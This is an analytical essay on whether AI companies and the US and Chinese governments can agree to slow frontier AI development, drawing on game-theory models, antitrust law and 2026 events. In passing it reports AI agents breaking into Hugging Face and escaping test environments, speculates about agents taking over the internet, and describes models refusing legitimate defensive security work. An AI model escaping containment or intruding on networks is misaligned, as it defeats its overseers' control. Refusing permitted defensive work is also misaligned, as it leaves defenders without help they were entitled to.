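Companies keep secrets for their own reasons. A week after Hugging Face disclosed the break-in, neither it nor OpenAI had given the exact date, according to Fortune's *AI executives demand OpenAI release more details* (2026), and OpenAI's president, Greg Brockman, avoided reporters' questions. OpenAI did publish a technical report in August, which an intelligence agency would probably not have done. But even a few weeks of silence can matter when other developers may have the same weakness.

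The response to the break-in also shows that the danger doesn't always come from the rival country. Hugging Face first asked American models to help analyze the attack, but their safeguards blocked the requests because they couldn't distinguish an attacker from a defender. It then used GLM-5.2, an open-weight model from the Chinese company Z.ai, instead. As Sherman observes, a Chinese model helped defend an American company that an American model had attacked. If the United States had banned Chinese models, Hugging Face couldn't have used GLM-5.2.

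The American government may have contributed to the problem. Platformer's *A big week for AI denialism* reports that the Trump administration had made companies limit their models' cyber abilities as a condition of release. That precaution made it harder to defend against another danger. Nvidia then formed an alliance of more than 40 companies and other organizations to develop open security tools. Platformer regards it mostly as a lobbying effort for open-source models, so even the response to the break-in became part of the competition among companies.

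Sabotage may be the hardest danger to assign to one race. A Chinese attack on an American data center would be part of the race between governments, but the training run that provoked it might have begun because OpenAI wanted to release a better model than Anthropic's.

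## Whether companies can agree to slow down

Companies that worry about these dangers could agree among themselves to go slower, without waiting for the US or Chinese government to act. In *The Role of Cooperation in Responsible AI Development* (2019), Askell, Brundage and Hadfield, who were all at OpenAI at the time, asked when such an agreement would work. They believed that many AI companies would like to take fewer risks than competition pushes them to, but that a company could lose too much by being careful alone.

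They name five conditions that make cooperation more likely. Each corresponds to a part of the earlier prisoner's dilemma, in which each developer gets 3 if both slow down and 2 if both race. If only one races, it gets 4 and the other gets 1.

| Condition | Meaning | Change in the example |
|---|---|---|
| **High trust** | Each company expects the others to keep their word | A thinks B is more likely to slow down |
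| **Shared upside** | Everyone gains a lot if all cooperate | The 3s rise |
| **Low exposure** | A company that cooperates alone loses little | The 1s rise |
| **Low advantage** | A company that cheats gains little | The 4s fall |
| **Shared downside** | Everyone suffers if nobody cooperates | The 2s fall |

Trust alone can't solve a true prisoner's dilemma. However sure A is that B will slow down, A still gets one point more by racing. But suppose that racing alone is worth only 2.5. If p is the probability that B slows down, A should slow down too when

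3p + 1(1 − p) > 2.5p + 2(1 − p), which is the same as p > 2/3.

Changing any one of the four payoffs by another half point in favor of slowing down lowers the trust A needs from two thirds to one half. For example, if slowing down alone gives A 1.5 instead of 1, A only has to think B is more likely than not to keep its word.

Askell and colleagues admit that going first may not be much of an advantage in AI, since latecomers in other industries often do better. As a worst case, they assume that companies care only about profit, but they warn that this assumption can be self-fulfilling, because a company that expects the worst of its rivals has little reason to trust them.

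### A model in which companies can respond

The companies in Bueno de Mesquita and colleagues' model decide once and can't react to each other. In *Cooperating against Catastrophe*, the economists Drew Fudenberg and Andrew Koh let two companies change speed at any time, anywhere between 0 (a pause) and 1 (racing). Each company's capability is the total of its past progress. Safety knowledge advances at a constant speed g, which is less than 1, so companies that keep racing eventually build systems that nobody knows how to make safe.

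Once the more capable company's systems are ahead of safety, a disaster can happen at any time and end both companies' profits for good. Pausing doesn't remove this danger immediately, because existing systems remain dangerous until safety catches up.

Each company's profit rises at rate α with its own capability and falls at rate β with its rival's. Since α is larger than β, both earn more when both advance equally. Suppose they are level with each other and with safety. If both move at safety's speed, which Fudenberg and Koh call pacing, they run no risk and their profits grow at g(α − β). If both race, profits grow at α − β, but they face a yearly disaster risk, h. In the simplest case, where h doesn't depend on how far ahead of safety they are, each dollar of current profit is worth

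- 1 / (r − g(α − β)) if they pace, and
- 1 / (r − (α − β) + h) if they race.

Here r is the discount rate, which measures how strongly companies prefer money now to money later. Pacing is worth more to both when

h > (1 − g)(α − β).

For example, if racing makes profits grow by 20% a year and safety advances at half of racing speed, the companies prefer to slow down together once the risk of disaster exceeds about 10% a year. The threshold is high because these companies count only their own lost profits. It would be lower if they also counted the harm to everyone else.

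Even when two companies would both gain by slowing down, each may be tempted to get ahead while the other holds back. Fudenberg and Koh find that the companies race when the risk is low, but can't both keep racing forever when it is high enough. At risk levels in between, each company does what it expects its rival to do, so either racing or restraint can last. Public promises could matter most in this middle range, because they can change what each company expects.

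An agreement between two companies to slow down can hold because breaking it gives only a temporary advantage. If one company pulls ahead, the other races until it catches up, while the leader stops somewhere past the safe level and waits. This depends on each company always being able to see the other's true capability.

Fudenberg and Koh therefore also consider a delay between building a system and releasing it, during which the rival can't see it. With safety again advancing at half speed, a company that cheated for six months before its rival noticed would gain the equivalent of three months of racing, while a one-month delay would gain it only two weeks. A longer delay makes cheating more attractive and pacing harder to sustain. Real developers do keep stronger systems in-house, including one of the two OpenAI models that broke into Hugging Face.

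The model has only two companies, though, and no outsider that could overtake both while they waited. Development in the model also costs nothing, whereas real companies could save billions by doing less of it.

### The July petition

In 2023 the Future of Life Institute, a nonprofit concerned with extreme risks, asked developers to pause large training runs for six months. Felstead (2026) notes in *Can Frontier AI Labs Lawfully Agree to Pause?* that tens of thousands of people signed the letter but no company paused. Any company that did would have had to pause without being confident that the others would too.

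In June 2026 Anthropic said it would expect to slow down or pause if other developers near the frontier verifiably did the same. It argued that a pause by one company would only change which company was in front. On July 28, employees of rival companies published a joint appeal, "Pacing the Frontier." The version Mowshowitz quotes in *Frontier Lab Employee Open Letter* had 1,224 signatures. The appeal had more than 1,300 by August 4, according to Josh Gottheimer's office's *STATEMENT* (2026), in which the New Jersey congressman endorsed it.

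Nolan (2026) reported in *More than 1,200 AI workers across Anthropic, DeepMind, OpenAI, and Meta* that the signatories included Amodei, Pachocki and Meta's chief scientist, Shengjia Zhao. They asked the US government to support an international effort to build the tools needed to pace AI development, but didn't ask anyone to slow down yet. One policy expert who had talked to many of the signatories told Nolan that they only wanted the ability to pause later, not a pause now.

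The companies therefore gave up very little by signing. Axios' *AI labs face prisoner's dilemma as momentum grows for safety slowdown* reports that OpenAI even helped shape the wording. But the petition showed that senior people at competing companies saw the same danger and knew that their rivals saw it too. This is some evidence of a shared downside, and perhaps the beginning of trust.

State politicians wanted the companies to go further on their own. In a letter of September 4, published by the New York State Assembly (2026), they called for a "Mutually Agreed Pacing Framework" that the companies would negotiate with each other and outsiders could verify. The politicians still wanted laws, but they expected AI to advance faster than government could act.

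### Nine hours in September

On September 12, Amodei (2026) called for slower progress across the industry in *We Must Pace the Frontier*. His first reason was that AI had advanced drastically faster since about the summer because it was increasingly helping to build its successors, a process called recursive self-improvement. His second was the Hugging Face break-in, which worried him because a group of more capable agents that behaved as badly could do far more damage. He thought such a group might be able to take over the whole internet within six to 12 months.

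Amodei had seen little point in a pause in 2023, since the models of that time were too weak to teach researchers much about controlling dangerous ones. Now he thought an extra year or two of work on alignment could greatly reduce the danger. He proposed three steps:

- Each company lets outside evaluators work inside it with access like that of employees. Anthropic committed to this at once, whatever its rivals did.
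- Companies in democratic countries agree on safety standards and on limits to the speed of progress.
- Democratic governments try to coordinate with authoritarian ones, above all China.

The evaluators address the problem of hidden capability in Fudenberg and Koh's model. If outsiders can see systems during training, a company that cheats has less time to build a secret lead.

The heads of three other companies responded within nine hours (Berkowitz, 2026, *AI's most powerful CEOs hit the brakes*). Amodei published at 10 a.m., and an hour later Elon Musk of SpaceXAI (formerly xAI) wrote "Dario is right." Altman agreed at 12:30 p.m., and at 7 p.m. Demis Hassabis of Google DeepMind said the direction was correct, although the details needed work. All three agreed in principle, but none promised a date, a maximum speed or a training run they would give up.

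Some critics of the industry welcomed the warning but distrusted its source. Karpf (2026), in *Who Should Pace the Frontier?*, agreed with Amodei that commercial incentives could cause a race to the bottom, but pointed out that Anthropic was leading the AI race and preparing to sell shares. A leading company has an interest in a rule that slows everyone down, since it may keep its lead. That doesn't explain why Musk agreed, as his company was not in front.

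### Shares, politicians and a lawsuit

AI shares fell after the announcements. David Sacks, by then a former White House official, dared OpenAI and Anthropic to slow down without waiting for the government, and said that if they didn't, everyone would know they wanted to use regulation to protect themselves from competitors. But in a prisoner's dilemma, even a company that sincerely wants everyone to slow down will refuse to do so alone, so refusing wouldn't show that it had lied.

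President Trump also rejected the calls. He called efforts to limit AI part of a "conspiracy" and asked why executives would want rules that could bankrupt them (Huamani, 2026, *Lawsuit says Anthropic, OpenAI, SpaceXAI and Google made illegal agreement*). Amodei had asked the government for a narrow antitrust waiver so that companies could have certain conversations about safety. Senator Josh Hawley, a Republican who often criticizes technology companies, had said at a recent hearing that there was "no world" in which he would give them an exemption.

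On September 18, four people who pay for ChatGPT, Claude, Grok or Gemini sued the four companies that make them in a federal court in California. They hope to represent subscribers nationwide. They argue that the companies agreed, mainly on September 12, to slow down, and that subscribers would get less for their money as a result. They also cite the July petition as evidence that the coordination began earlier.

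The plaintiffs do not object to a company slowing down on its own. Fortune's *Lawsuit claims Anthropic, OpenAI, SpaceXAI and Google violated antitrust laws* (2026) notes that they also do not object to companies asking Congress or the White House for regulation. Their lead lawyer accepts that AI could kill everyone, and says this is more likely if private agreements among profit-seeking companies control its safety.

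### What the companies did next

Fortune reported on September 26 that OpenAI was pausing training for a second time because its agents had escaped a test environment again. A company that pauses after its own accident is fixing a fault, and it might do that without considering the industry's pace.

Three days later, OpenAI, Anthropic, Google, Meta, xAI and Nvidia signed the White House Accord on Super Intelligence. The one-page document calls for four layers of controls and auditing, including outside evaluators and independent oversight by company boards (Basu, 2026, *Trump's AI "constitution" crowns day of accelerating ambition*). Trump called it "morally binding," but it is voluntary (Mascellino, 2026, *Trump, Six AI Giants Sign 'Super Intelligence' Safety Accord*). Basu summarizes its terms as telling companies to press ahead and police themselves. Amodei called it only a start. The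 same day, OpenAI announced a range of more independent AI products, including a personal assistant.

Companies kept releasing new models. Meta introduced Muse Wonder on October 12. In November, Anthropic introduced Claude Fable 5.2 and Mythos 5.2, and Artificial Analysis, a testing company, published results for OpenAI's GPT-6.2 Sol. On December 2, OpenAI opened its personal agents to subscribers paying $20 a month. Nobody had promised to stop releasing models, and the companies may have begun training these before September, so the releases don't prove that anyone broke a promise. A better sign of a company's pace is when it starts its next large training run.

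On November 30, Amodei (2026), in *We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2*, announced several steps Anthropic was taking alone. It postponed the start of its next frontier model's pretraining, the first and largest stage of training, from November to January. Rojas (2026), in *Anthropic delays next frontier Claude model pretraining to January*, reports that it was also moving more than 100 technical employees to safety projects from teams that make models more capable. The delay of at least six weeks would give the company time to improve its alignment work and the security of its weights. The Chinese technology outlet 爱范儿's *刚刚，Claude 宣布推迟新模型训练，ChatGPT 也开始劝大家别卷了* (2026) adds that Anthropic will wait longer if the work isn't finished by January.

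Anthropic also adopted what The Straits Times' *Anthropic CEO Amodei outlines plan to put ‘speed limit’ on AI* (2026) calls a speed limit. For 14 days after training a model that advances the frontier, the company won't use it in research to make future models more capable. The wait may get longer, but Parekh's newsletter post *AI* (2026), drawing on Reuters, points out that Amodei wants the law to require 60 to 90 days.

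In *Dario Amodei quantifies how much Anthropic is willing to pace the frontier*, the mathematician Häggström (2026) finds the offer hopelessly small. He had earlier compared AI development to driving at 90 kilometers an hour in fog near the Grand Canyon, and accused Amodei of proposing to slow down only to 50. He now thinks 85 would be more accurate. If AI went through six more generations before becoming extremely powerful, as he supposes, the waits would total 12 weeks. The real delay would be shorter, because Anthropic can keep using the previous model for research during each wait.

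Six weeks is a more serious concession, because a company could lose the lead in that time. First place on Epoch AI's index once changed hands after 16 days. But investors didn't punish Anthropic for the delay. Nolan (2026), in *Anthropic hits pause on the release of its next AI model*, reports that its shares jumped, and Parekh puts the rise at about 8% in early trading. One morning's trading can't show how investors would react to a longer delay, but it suggests that a company may risk less by slowing down slightly on its own than executives often say.

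OpenAI didn't announce a matching delay. But on the same day, Altman and Greg Brockman published an essay asking AI companies to set common safety standards for superintelligence and to limit how far its intelligence exceeds that of humans, according to 爱范儿. In *Anthropic CEO delays model training, urges AI guardrails*, Lotz (2026) also describes OpenAI as echoing the call for guardrails. By early December, one of the four companies that had endorsed pacing had publicly delayed a frontier training run for that purpose.

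### How antitrust law treats a slowdown

Antitrust law restricts agreements between competitors that reduce competition. The central US rule is Section 1 of the Sherman Act, an 1890 law that prohibits agreements "in restraint of trade." Courts judge most agreements between competitors by the rule of reason, weighing the benefits to competition against the harm. They condemn a few kinds outright, whatever the justification. These include agreements to restrict output, and Felstead argues that a court could see a joint pause as one, since competitors would be agreeing not to develop or release products.

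How risky an agreement is depends on its form. The researchers Jide Alaga and Jonas Schuett have proposed that when a model fails a test for dangerous abilities, its developer stops work on it, other developers stop work on similar models, and all of them resume once they have met a safety standard. Felstead compares three versions:

- **Voluntary pauses.** Each company decides for itself, perhaps under public pressure. This is legally safe because there is no agreement, but no company can count on the others.
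- **A shared auditor.** Each company signs a separate contract with the same auditor, which runs the tests and orders the pauses. This is easier to defend, although one company's failed test still holds back another's product.
- **A formal agreement.** The companies promise one another to pause. This carries the greatest legal risk.

The law thus makes it harder to meet the conditions for cooperation. A company will trust its rivals more if they have made firm commitments, accepted inspections and agreed to penalties for cheating. But these measures would also help a plaintiff prove that an agreement existed.

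An agreement to slow down may violate antitrust law even if its purpose is safety. An association of engineers tried to justify a ban on competitive bidding by arguing that price competition would make buildings and other projects more dangerous. The Supreme Court rejected this argument in 1978 because the Sherman Act is based on the premise that competition is good, and competitors may not decide otherwise. A court might treat a possible global catastrophe differently, but a company would have to risk years of litigation and damages of three times the harm to find out.

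The September lawsuit may fail because its evidence of an agreement is mostly public statements, and Altman's reply to Amodei included no plan to train any model more slowly. But even a weak case can make companies' lawyers cautious. Altman said that OpenAI didn't need to wait for an exemption to begin the work, which is true of precautions it takes alone.

People who want clearer rules mostly don't want a broad exemption. Amodei asked for a waiver that would cover only certain conversations. Felstead would like the Justice Department and the Federal Trade Commission, which enforce antitrust law, to publish guidance on when a pause would get the more lenient treatment. Most of the antitrust experts who answered anonymously in the U.S. Chamber of Commerce's *AI & Antitrust* (2026) opposed an exemption, but many wanted guidance, such as letters in which the Justice Department says whether it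 would challenge a particular plan.

One of the experts noted that industries have a long history of setting anticompetitive standards in the name of safety. That suspicion is reasonable here too, because Anthropic and OpenAI could both save billions on computing by agreeing to train less, even if their models were perfectly safe. The companies in Fudenberg and Koh's model don't have this motive, because development costs them nothing and they earn more when both advance, so they slow down only for fear of disaster.

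Whether an agreement to slow down is a cartel is better judged by how it works than by the companies' motives for signing it. A private deal to buy fewer chips would look like a cartel. An agreement would look less like one if outsiders decided which training was too dangerous and the companies still competed on price and in everything else they sell.

### Laws that would bind every competitor

A law could slow the companies without any of these problems, because a company that obeys a legal requirement isn't conspiring with its rivals. It would also remove most of the companies' need to trust each other. The laws that states have passed so far make companies disclose information but don't limit their speed. Transformer's *The strongest AI bills yet* (2026) describes federal proposals that would go further, but none of them had become law by early December 2026.

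| Law or proposal | Status | Main requirements | Would it slow all American rivals? |
|---|---|---|---|
| **California's SB 53** | In force since January 2026 | Published safety frameworks, incident reports within 15 days and protection for whistleblowers | No |
| **New York's RAISE Act** | Takes effect on January 1, 2027 | Published frameworks and incident reports within 72 hours | No |
| **Illinois' SB 315** | Takes effect at the start of 2027 | Similar rules, plus yearly independent audits from 2028 | No |
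| **FRONTIER Act** | Federal bill | A regulator that could block dangerous models, but no binding federal safety standards | Only if the regulator blocked their models |
| **MONITOR Act** | Federal bill | Government approval before release of an advanced model | It would slow releases, but not necessarily training |
| **SAFE AI Act** | Discussion draft | Government evaluators inside companies, liability for harm and possible limits on how fast capabilities grow | Yes, if the government used its power to set limits |

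The state laws treat large rivals equally. New York's law applies to frontier developers with more than $500 million in annual revenue, which includes both OpenAI and Anthropic. A fine of up to $1 million for a first violation is tiny for either company. But the audits in Illinois could make it harder to hide a broken promise.

A rule that covers only releases could make pacing harder. If approval takes three months, a company may have a much stronger model in-house than its rivals can see. In Fudenberg and Koh's model, this delay in what rivals can see encourages cheating. The company could also use the unreleased model to build the next one while it waits. The SAFE AI Act and Amodei would both deal with this by putting evaluators inside the companies. Amodei's other principles for a law are risk assessments, testing and audits, a speed limit on self-improvement, and pacing of the frontier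 as a whole. According to 爱范儿, he wants regulators to have the power to stop a training run.

Of the three federal proposals, only the SAFE AI Act would let the government directly limit how fast every American developer improves its models. But it had one Republican supporter, and most of its measures would take 18 months to start. Companies would need another way to restrain one another in the meantime.

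The US government has already delayed models without a new law. Nolan reports that in the summer of 2026, Anthropic suspended Fable 5 and Mythos 5 for several weeks to comply with export controls, and OpenAI had to delay the full release of GPT-5.6. But officials made these decisions model by model, with few published rules. When the government holds back one company's model and not its rival's, it changes who is ahead but may not slow the race.

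### Other companies or China

The July petition cited pressure on "each company—and country," but companies mostly point to one another to explain why none of them can slow down alone. Anthropic did so in June, and the experts who spoke to Nolan feared that a company acting alone would fall behind less cautious competitors. A rule for American companies would remove most of this obstacle without the Chinese government's cooperation.

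Companies cite China mainly to argue that even a joint slowdown has to be short. Amodei wrote that if democracies slowed down by more than their companies' lead over Chinese ones, Chinese projects would overtake them. Sacks and other opponents of pacing in Silicon Valley made a broader argument on September 12, saying that any slowdown would help adversaries catch up.

Amodei's own figures are hard to reconcile. He hopes to gain a year or two for alignment, but the American lead is probably between four and nine months. If American companies lost a month of their lead for every month they slowed down, the lead would be gone before they had gained one year. He wants to keep export controls in place and seek an agreement with China, which could allow more time, but the companies control neither.

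A one-month slowdown by American companies might shrink their lead over China by less than a month, because Chinese developers learn from American models and would probably slow down too. Nobody has measured the size of this effect. Anthropic's six-week delay is much shorter than even a four-month lead, so China did not prevent the other three companies from doing the same.

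## Whether governments can agree to slow down

Any slowdown that outlasts the American lead would need China to slow down too, and only the two governments can arrange that. Each government also has powers at home that companies lack. The US government, for example, could put the same limit on Anthropic, OpenAI and Google, send inspectors into their data centers, and fine or imprison people who cheat.

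No outside authority can force the United States and China to slow down. The United Nations Security Council can impose sanctions on a country, but both governments can veto them, so an agreement on AI would last only as long as both wanted to keep it. The United States and the Soviet Union faced a similar problem in 1946, when the United States proposed an international authority over atomic energy, known as the Baruch Plan. The Americans wanted to keep their bombs until inspections were working, the Soviet Union wanted the bombs banned first, and the plan failed.

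### A model of two states and a moratorium

In *Are we Doomed to an AI Race?*, Roussel, Lauwaert and colleagues (2026) asked when two states would choose to pause developing superintelligence. Their model resembles the one by Armstrong and colleagues, except that a disaster can be worse than losing the race. In the model, a state that wins after racing has a 15% chance of losing control of its AI, while one that wins after pausing has no such risk. The 15% figure is based loosely on surveys of researchers.

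A state that wins safely gets 1. If its rival wins safely, it gets 1 − W, where W is the winner's advantage, so it gets nothing when W is 1. If there is a disaster, both states lose C, whichever of them causes it.

Suppose the two states are level, W is 1, and there is little uncertainty about what it takes to build superintelligence (0.1 on the paper's scale). If both pause or both race, each has an even chance of winning. If only one races, its chance rises to 82%. Its expected payoff is then 0.82 × (0.85 − 0.15C), compared with 0.5 if both pause. Pausing is therefore better when C is above about 1.6 if the rival also pauses, but only when C is above about 8.9 if the rival races.

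Between these two values, each state does best to copy the other. The table shows what a state can expect when C is 5.

| | Rival pauses | Rival races |
|---|---|---|
| **State pauses** | 0.50 | −0.43 |
| **State races** | 0.08 | −0.33 |

With these payoffs, a state should pause if it sees at least a 20% chance that its rival will. If C is only 2, that threshold rises to 79%. If C is below 1.6, the state races whatever its rival does.

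The result depends on how leaders compare disaster with defeat. An official who considers them equally bad has a C of 0 and will race. A smaller prize makes pausing easier. For example, lowering W to 0.7 reduces the two thresholds to about 0.8 and 5.9. President Trump has written "WHOEVER WINS AI, WINS!", which suggests a W close to 1.

A gap between the states also matters, because in this model the country that is behind is harder to persuade to pause. Suppose the leader would win 88% of the time if both made the same choice. The leader should then pause whatever the follower does once C passes 1.4, but the follower should join only if C is above 3.6. American officials, however, tend to worry about what their own country would give up.

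The model may make pausing look better than it is. In it, if both states pause, one of them still builds superintelligence and wins, with no risk. A real pause might end with nobody knowing how to control such a system, and a lasting ban would leave no winner. Two of the seven authors work at the Future of Life Institute, which campaigns for a ban, though their affiliation doesn't affect the model's algebra.

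Roussel and colleagues believe that leaders' estimates of C are rising. Much of their evidence dates from 2023, including President Biden's order on AI safety and a British summit at which 28 countries signed a declaration on AI's dangers. Trump revoked Biden's order in January 2025. The *Qiushi* essay on loss of control is more recent evidence for their view, at least for China.

### The Manhattan Trap

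*The Manhattan Trap* (Katzke and Futerman, 2025) argues that the usual reasons for racing to superintelligence are also reasons not to race. People who favor a race assume that superintelligence would give the first state to build it a decisive military advantage. They also assume that states understand this and care most about their own survival.

If they are right, a rival that expects to lose its nuclear deterrent has good reason to attack before the project is finished. The advantage would also have to arrive very suddenly, because other states could otherwise catch up or intervene. But a sudden advance leaves the least time to learn how to control the system, and an AI that could defeat a superpower's armed forces could also threaten the country that built it. Even a controlled system would give whoever commanded it an overwhelming advantage over Congress, the courts and the public,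 so an American victory could end the democracy that the race was meant to protect.

Katzke and Futerman conclude that both states would rather hold back together than race, which makes the situation a trust dilemma, not a prisoner's dilemma. In their example, each state gets 10 if both hold back and 1 if both race. A state that races alone gets 2, and the other gets 0. If p is the chance that the rival holds back, a state should hold back when

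10p > 2p + 1(1 − p), which is the same as p > 1/9.

Very little trust would be enough, but only because they chose such a high payoff for mutual restraint.

The argument applies only to people who expect a decisive advantage. Someone who wants the United States ahead for ordinary economic and military reasons can accept the whole argument and still want that lead, and Katzke and Futerman say that a country can seek a general technological lead without racing to superintelligence. The assumption that states are well informed is also doubtful, because leaders may understand the advantage they could gain but dismiss the danger.

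They also describe a state deciding whether to start a superintelligence project. But American companies are already working toward superintelligence for their customers and investors, so the US government can't stay out of the race unless it stops them.

### The danger of a rival's lead

Amodei also thinks superintelligence could be decisive, but he worries more about an authoritarian country getting it first. In his 2024 essay *Machines of Loving Grace*, which Katzke and Futerman quote, he wanted a coalition of democracies to use AI for "robust military superiority." In 2026 he called for pacing but kept part of this view. He still wanted export controls and didn't want democracies to slow down by more than their lead.

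An example from Katzke and Futerman shows why a state might agree with him. Suppose the United States sees a 10% chance of losing control of its own superintelligence if it builds one, and a 20% chance that China will build one if the United States holds back. If Chinese dominance would be as bad as losing control, the United States should go ahead. It should hold back if an agreement could lower China's chance to less than 10%, or if it considers losing control much more than twice as bad as Chinese dominance. The physicist Arthur Compton took an extreme position on this kind of trade-off during the Second World War, when he said it would be better to accept slavery under the Nazis than to risk an atomic test that might destroy humanity.

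Leopold Aschenbrenner, a former OpenAI researcher, added in 2024 that a lead can make AI safer, because the leader can use some of it to work on alignment. *Superintelligence and the Triple Risk of an AI Race* objects that this assumes both that China wouldn't attack first and that Washington could later persuade or force Beijing to accept its safety rules. Aschenbrenner's argument also assumes the American government would want to use its lead for safety, which Trump's rejection of pacing makes hard to believe. Anthropic did give up at least six weeks, but that was a company's decision, not the government's.

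Some Chinese companies are aiming for superintelligence, though Beijing may not be. Roussel and colleagues cite the American Enterprise Institute, a think tank that opposes a moratorium, which noted that Alibaba's chief executive, Eddie Wu, had announced a plan to reach superintelligence and more than $53 billion in investment. If a Chinese company succeeded, its government would gain the lead whether or not Beijing had planned it.

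Fear of a rival's lead is a good reason for a country not to stop alone for years, but a weak reason to refuse a limit that binds both countries, as long as each can tell whether the other is obeying it.

### What inspectors could check

The easiest things to check are large and physical.

| What an agreement might limit | How the other side could check | What it could miss |
|---|---|---|
| **Advanced chips** | Records from the few factories that make them | Smuggled chips and undeclared factories |
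| **Large data centers** | Satellite pictures and electricity use | What the computers inside are doing |
| **Large training runs** | Inspectors, whistleblowers and chips that record their own use | Runs split among several sites or disguised as other work |
| **Better training methods** | Almost nothing except spies and defectors | Most discoveries |
| **Military use of existing models** | Inspections that armed forces would probably refuse | Nearly everything |

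Political scientists Andrew Coe and Jane Vaynman, whom Katzke and Futerman cite, argue that arms control is rare because inspections can reveal too much. An American inspector who visited a Chinese data center to look for forbidden training might also learn which military systems ran there and how to disable them. But if inspectors see less, they can't be sure that nobody is cheating.

Vaynman and Volpe found that this problem is worst when military and civilian uses look alike and the technology is widespread in both the armed forces and the economy. AI in general has both features. Katzke and Futerman think a superintelligence project would be easier to inspect, because it would need the largest data centers and wouldn't yet be part of the economy. States could also keep the project's computers separate from those that run military AI.

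That looks less convincing now that the largest data centers train commercial models, which an inspector couldn't tell apart from steps toward superintelligence. An agreement would probably have to limit every large training run, including purely commercial ones. The limit would also have to fall over time, since better methods let developers do more with the same chips. *Superintelligence and the Triple Risk of an AI Race* predicts that such methods will eventually make superintelligence possible on widely available hardware.

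Cheating matters more between states than between companies. If OpenAI secretly broke an agreement with Anthropic, Anthropic might lose customers, but it could speed up again and perhaps recover. The agreement in Fudenberg and Koh's model works because a company that falls behind can catch up. A state that discovered a rival's secret superintelligence might never get that chance. It could respond with sanctions or sabotage, or even bomb the data center, which the AI researcher Eliezer Yudkowsky has said countries should be willing to do. Katzke and Futerman think fear of a renewed race might be enough to enforce an agreement, but this works only if states detect cheating before it succeeds.

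How good the inspections have to be depends on what a government fears. In the model by Roussel and colleagues, a state with a C of 5 could accept weak inspections because it needs only 20% confidence in its rival, while a state with a C of 2 needs 79%. People who worry most about losing control can therefore support an agreement that people who worry most about China would find reckless, even if both groups agree on how likely China is to cheat.

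In *AI Governance to Avoid Extinction*, Barnett and Scher (2025) want governments to prepare before they settle this argument. Both work at the Machine Intelligence Research Institute, which thinks the present course will probably lead to extinction. They propose an "Off Switch," meaning the laws, institutions and monitoring that would let countries halt frontier AI together if they chose to. They favor an eventual halt, possibly for decades, but someone who opposes a halt could still want countries to be able to carry one out. The AI company employees who signed the July petition asked for something similar.

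### What Trump and Xi agreed

American and Chinese officials held their first dialogue on AI in September 2026, during a round of trade talks, according to Global Times' *China, US hold first dialogue on AI* (2026). Xi then made a state visit to Washington, which ended on September 25. The Business Times' *‘Under human control’* (2026) reported that he urged safeguards on AI while Trump resisted curbs.

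After the visit, both governments committed in writing to hold a regular dialogue "to exchange views on risks and benefits," with another round in November, and to set up a channel for communicating about AI incidents. ChinaTechNews.com's *U.S. And China Vow Greater Cooperation On AI* (2026) quotes nearly identical statements of these commitments from the White House and China's State Council, though the American one uses Trump's preferred term, "super intelligence," where the Chinese one uses AI. CBS News' *Trump and Xi agree to set up AI safety channel* adds that the two countries agreed to speed up work on military crisis communications, but describes no major breakthroughs.

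The results of the November summit in Shenzhen are less definite. Trump and Xi agreed on "minimum guardrails," according to BigGo Finance's *US, China Leaders Agree on "Minimum Guardrails" for AI at Third Summit* (2026), and Trump said they had discussed superintelligence. The next day, Treasury Secretary Scott Bessent told CNBC the two leaders had also agreed that humans should always be involved in military decisions that use AI (AsiaOne, *Trump, Xi agreed that military AI decisions should involve humans, Bessent says*, 2026). This is one official's spoken account, whereas both governments published the September commitments. Udinmwen (2026), in *Trump and Xi agreed to keep humans in charge of military AI*, notes that neither side has explained how the agreement would work.

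"Involved" could mean very little. When AI helped American planners select more than 1,000 targets in Iran in a day, one person approving all of them would have had less than 90 seconds for each. The incident channel may be more useful. If an American company's AI agents escaped and broke into a Chinese network, Chinese officials might mistake this for an attack by the US government, and a quick call could prevent retaliation.

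But none of these commitments limits chips, training or releases. The United States even tightened its chip controls just before the Shenzhen summit.

The two governments could also help each other without an agreement. *Superintelligence and the Triple Risk of an AI Race* describes how, during the Cold War, the United States told the Soviet Union about devices that prevent unauthorized use of nuclear weapons. Neither government today wants the other to lose control of its AI, so each has reason to share methods for preventing it. But unlike a lock on a warhead, a method that makes AI follow instructions more reliably may also make it a better weapon.

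### Deals that must survive at home

The political scientist Robert Putnam described international negotiation as a two-level game in his 1988 article *Diplomacy and Domestic Politics*. Leaders bargain with foreign governments at one level and with legislators, interest groups and officials at home at the other. He called the deals a country would accept at home its "win-set." Two leaders can reach a lasting agreement only if their countries' win-sets overlap.

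Suppose Beijing would accept American inspectors only if Washington lifted at least 30% of its chip restrictions, and Congress would tolerate lifting no more than 20%. The two presidents couldn't make a lasting deal even if both wanted one. Putnam pointed out that domestic opposition can help a negotiator, who can truthfully say that Congress will never accept the other side's terms. But if both countries have too little room to compromise, they can't reach a deal.

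American companies could influence whether Congress accepts a deal in which China allows inspections in return for looser chip controls. Nvidia has a commercial interest in lifting the controls, so its lobbying might make such a deal easier. Anthropic wants both pacing and strict export controls, and it would have to choose between them if China accepted inspections only on those terms.

A US treaty needs the votes of two thirds of the senators present, or 67 if all of them vote. A president can make a less formal agreement alone, but the next president can abandon it, as Trump did in 2018 with Obama's 2015 Iran nuclear deal. Beijing would have reason to worry that an agreement might not last. It doesn't face a hostile legislature, but it would still need its army, provinces and companies to comply.

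Putnam also distinguished between governments that break a promise on purpose and those that can't keep it. Washington could easily end up in the second group. If Trump promised Xi to limit the speed of frontier AI development, he would need legal power over American developers to keep his word, and Congress hasn't passed any of the bills that would give him that power.

Foreign agreements can also change politics at home. Putnam's main example was the 1978 economic summit in Bonn, where West Germany agreed to stimulate its economy and the United States agreed to let domestic oil prices rise. Each policy already had influential supporters at home who couldn't win alone, and the deal helped them prevail. An agreement with China could likewise help Americans who want to limit the speed of AI development, because their opponents could no longer say that China would race ahead.

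### Which race to ease first

The US government doesn't need an agreement with China to slow American companies for a few months. The lowest estimate of their lead over Chinese companies is four months, so a three-month limit on all of them would probably leave them ahead. Negotiations between governments take longer. The first US-Soviet agreements to limit nuclear missiles took two and a half years to negotiate, from November 1969 to May 1972, even though both countries already knew how to count missiles.

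A long slowdown is different because the follower may catch up. In the model by Roussel and colleagues, a leader with an 88% chance of winning should pause alone if C is 2. But if the follower keeps racing and draws level, C would have to be at least 8.9 for the leader to keep pausing alone, so at 2 it should start racing again. A pause that began in the United States could therefore end in a closer and more dangerous race unless China joined before it caught up.

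Easing the race between governments first wouldn't be enough to slow the companies. A deal on military decisions or nuclear weapons would leave Anthropic, OpenAI and Google competing as before. A deal that limited training could slow them, but only if each government could enforce it at home. Waiting for Beijing to agree would also delay the domestic inspections and legal powers that such a deal requires.

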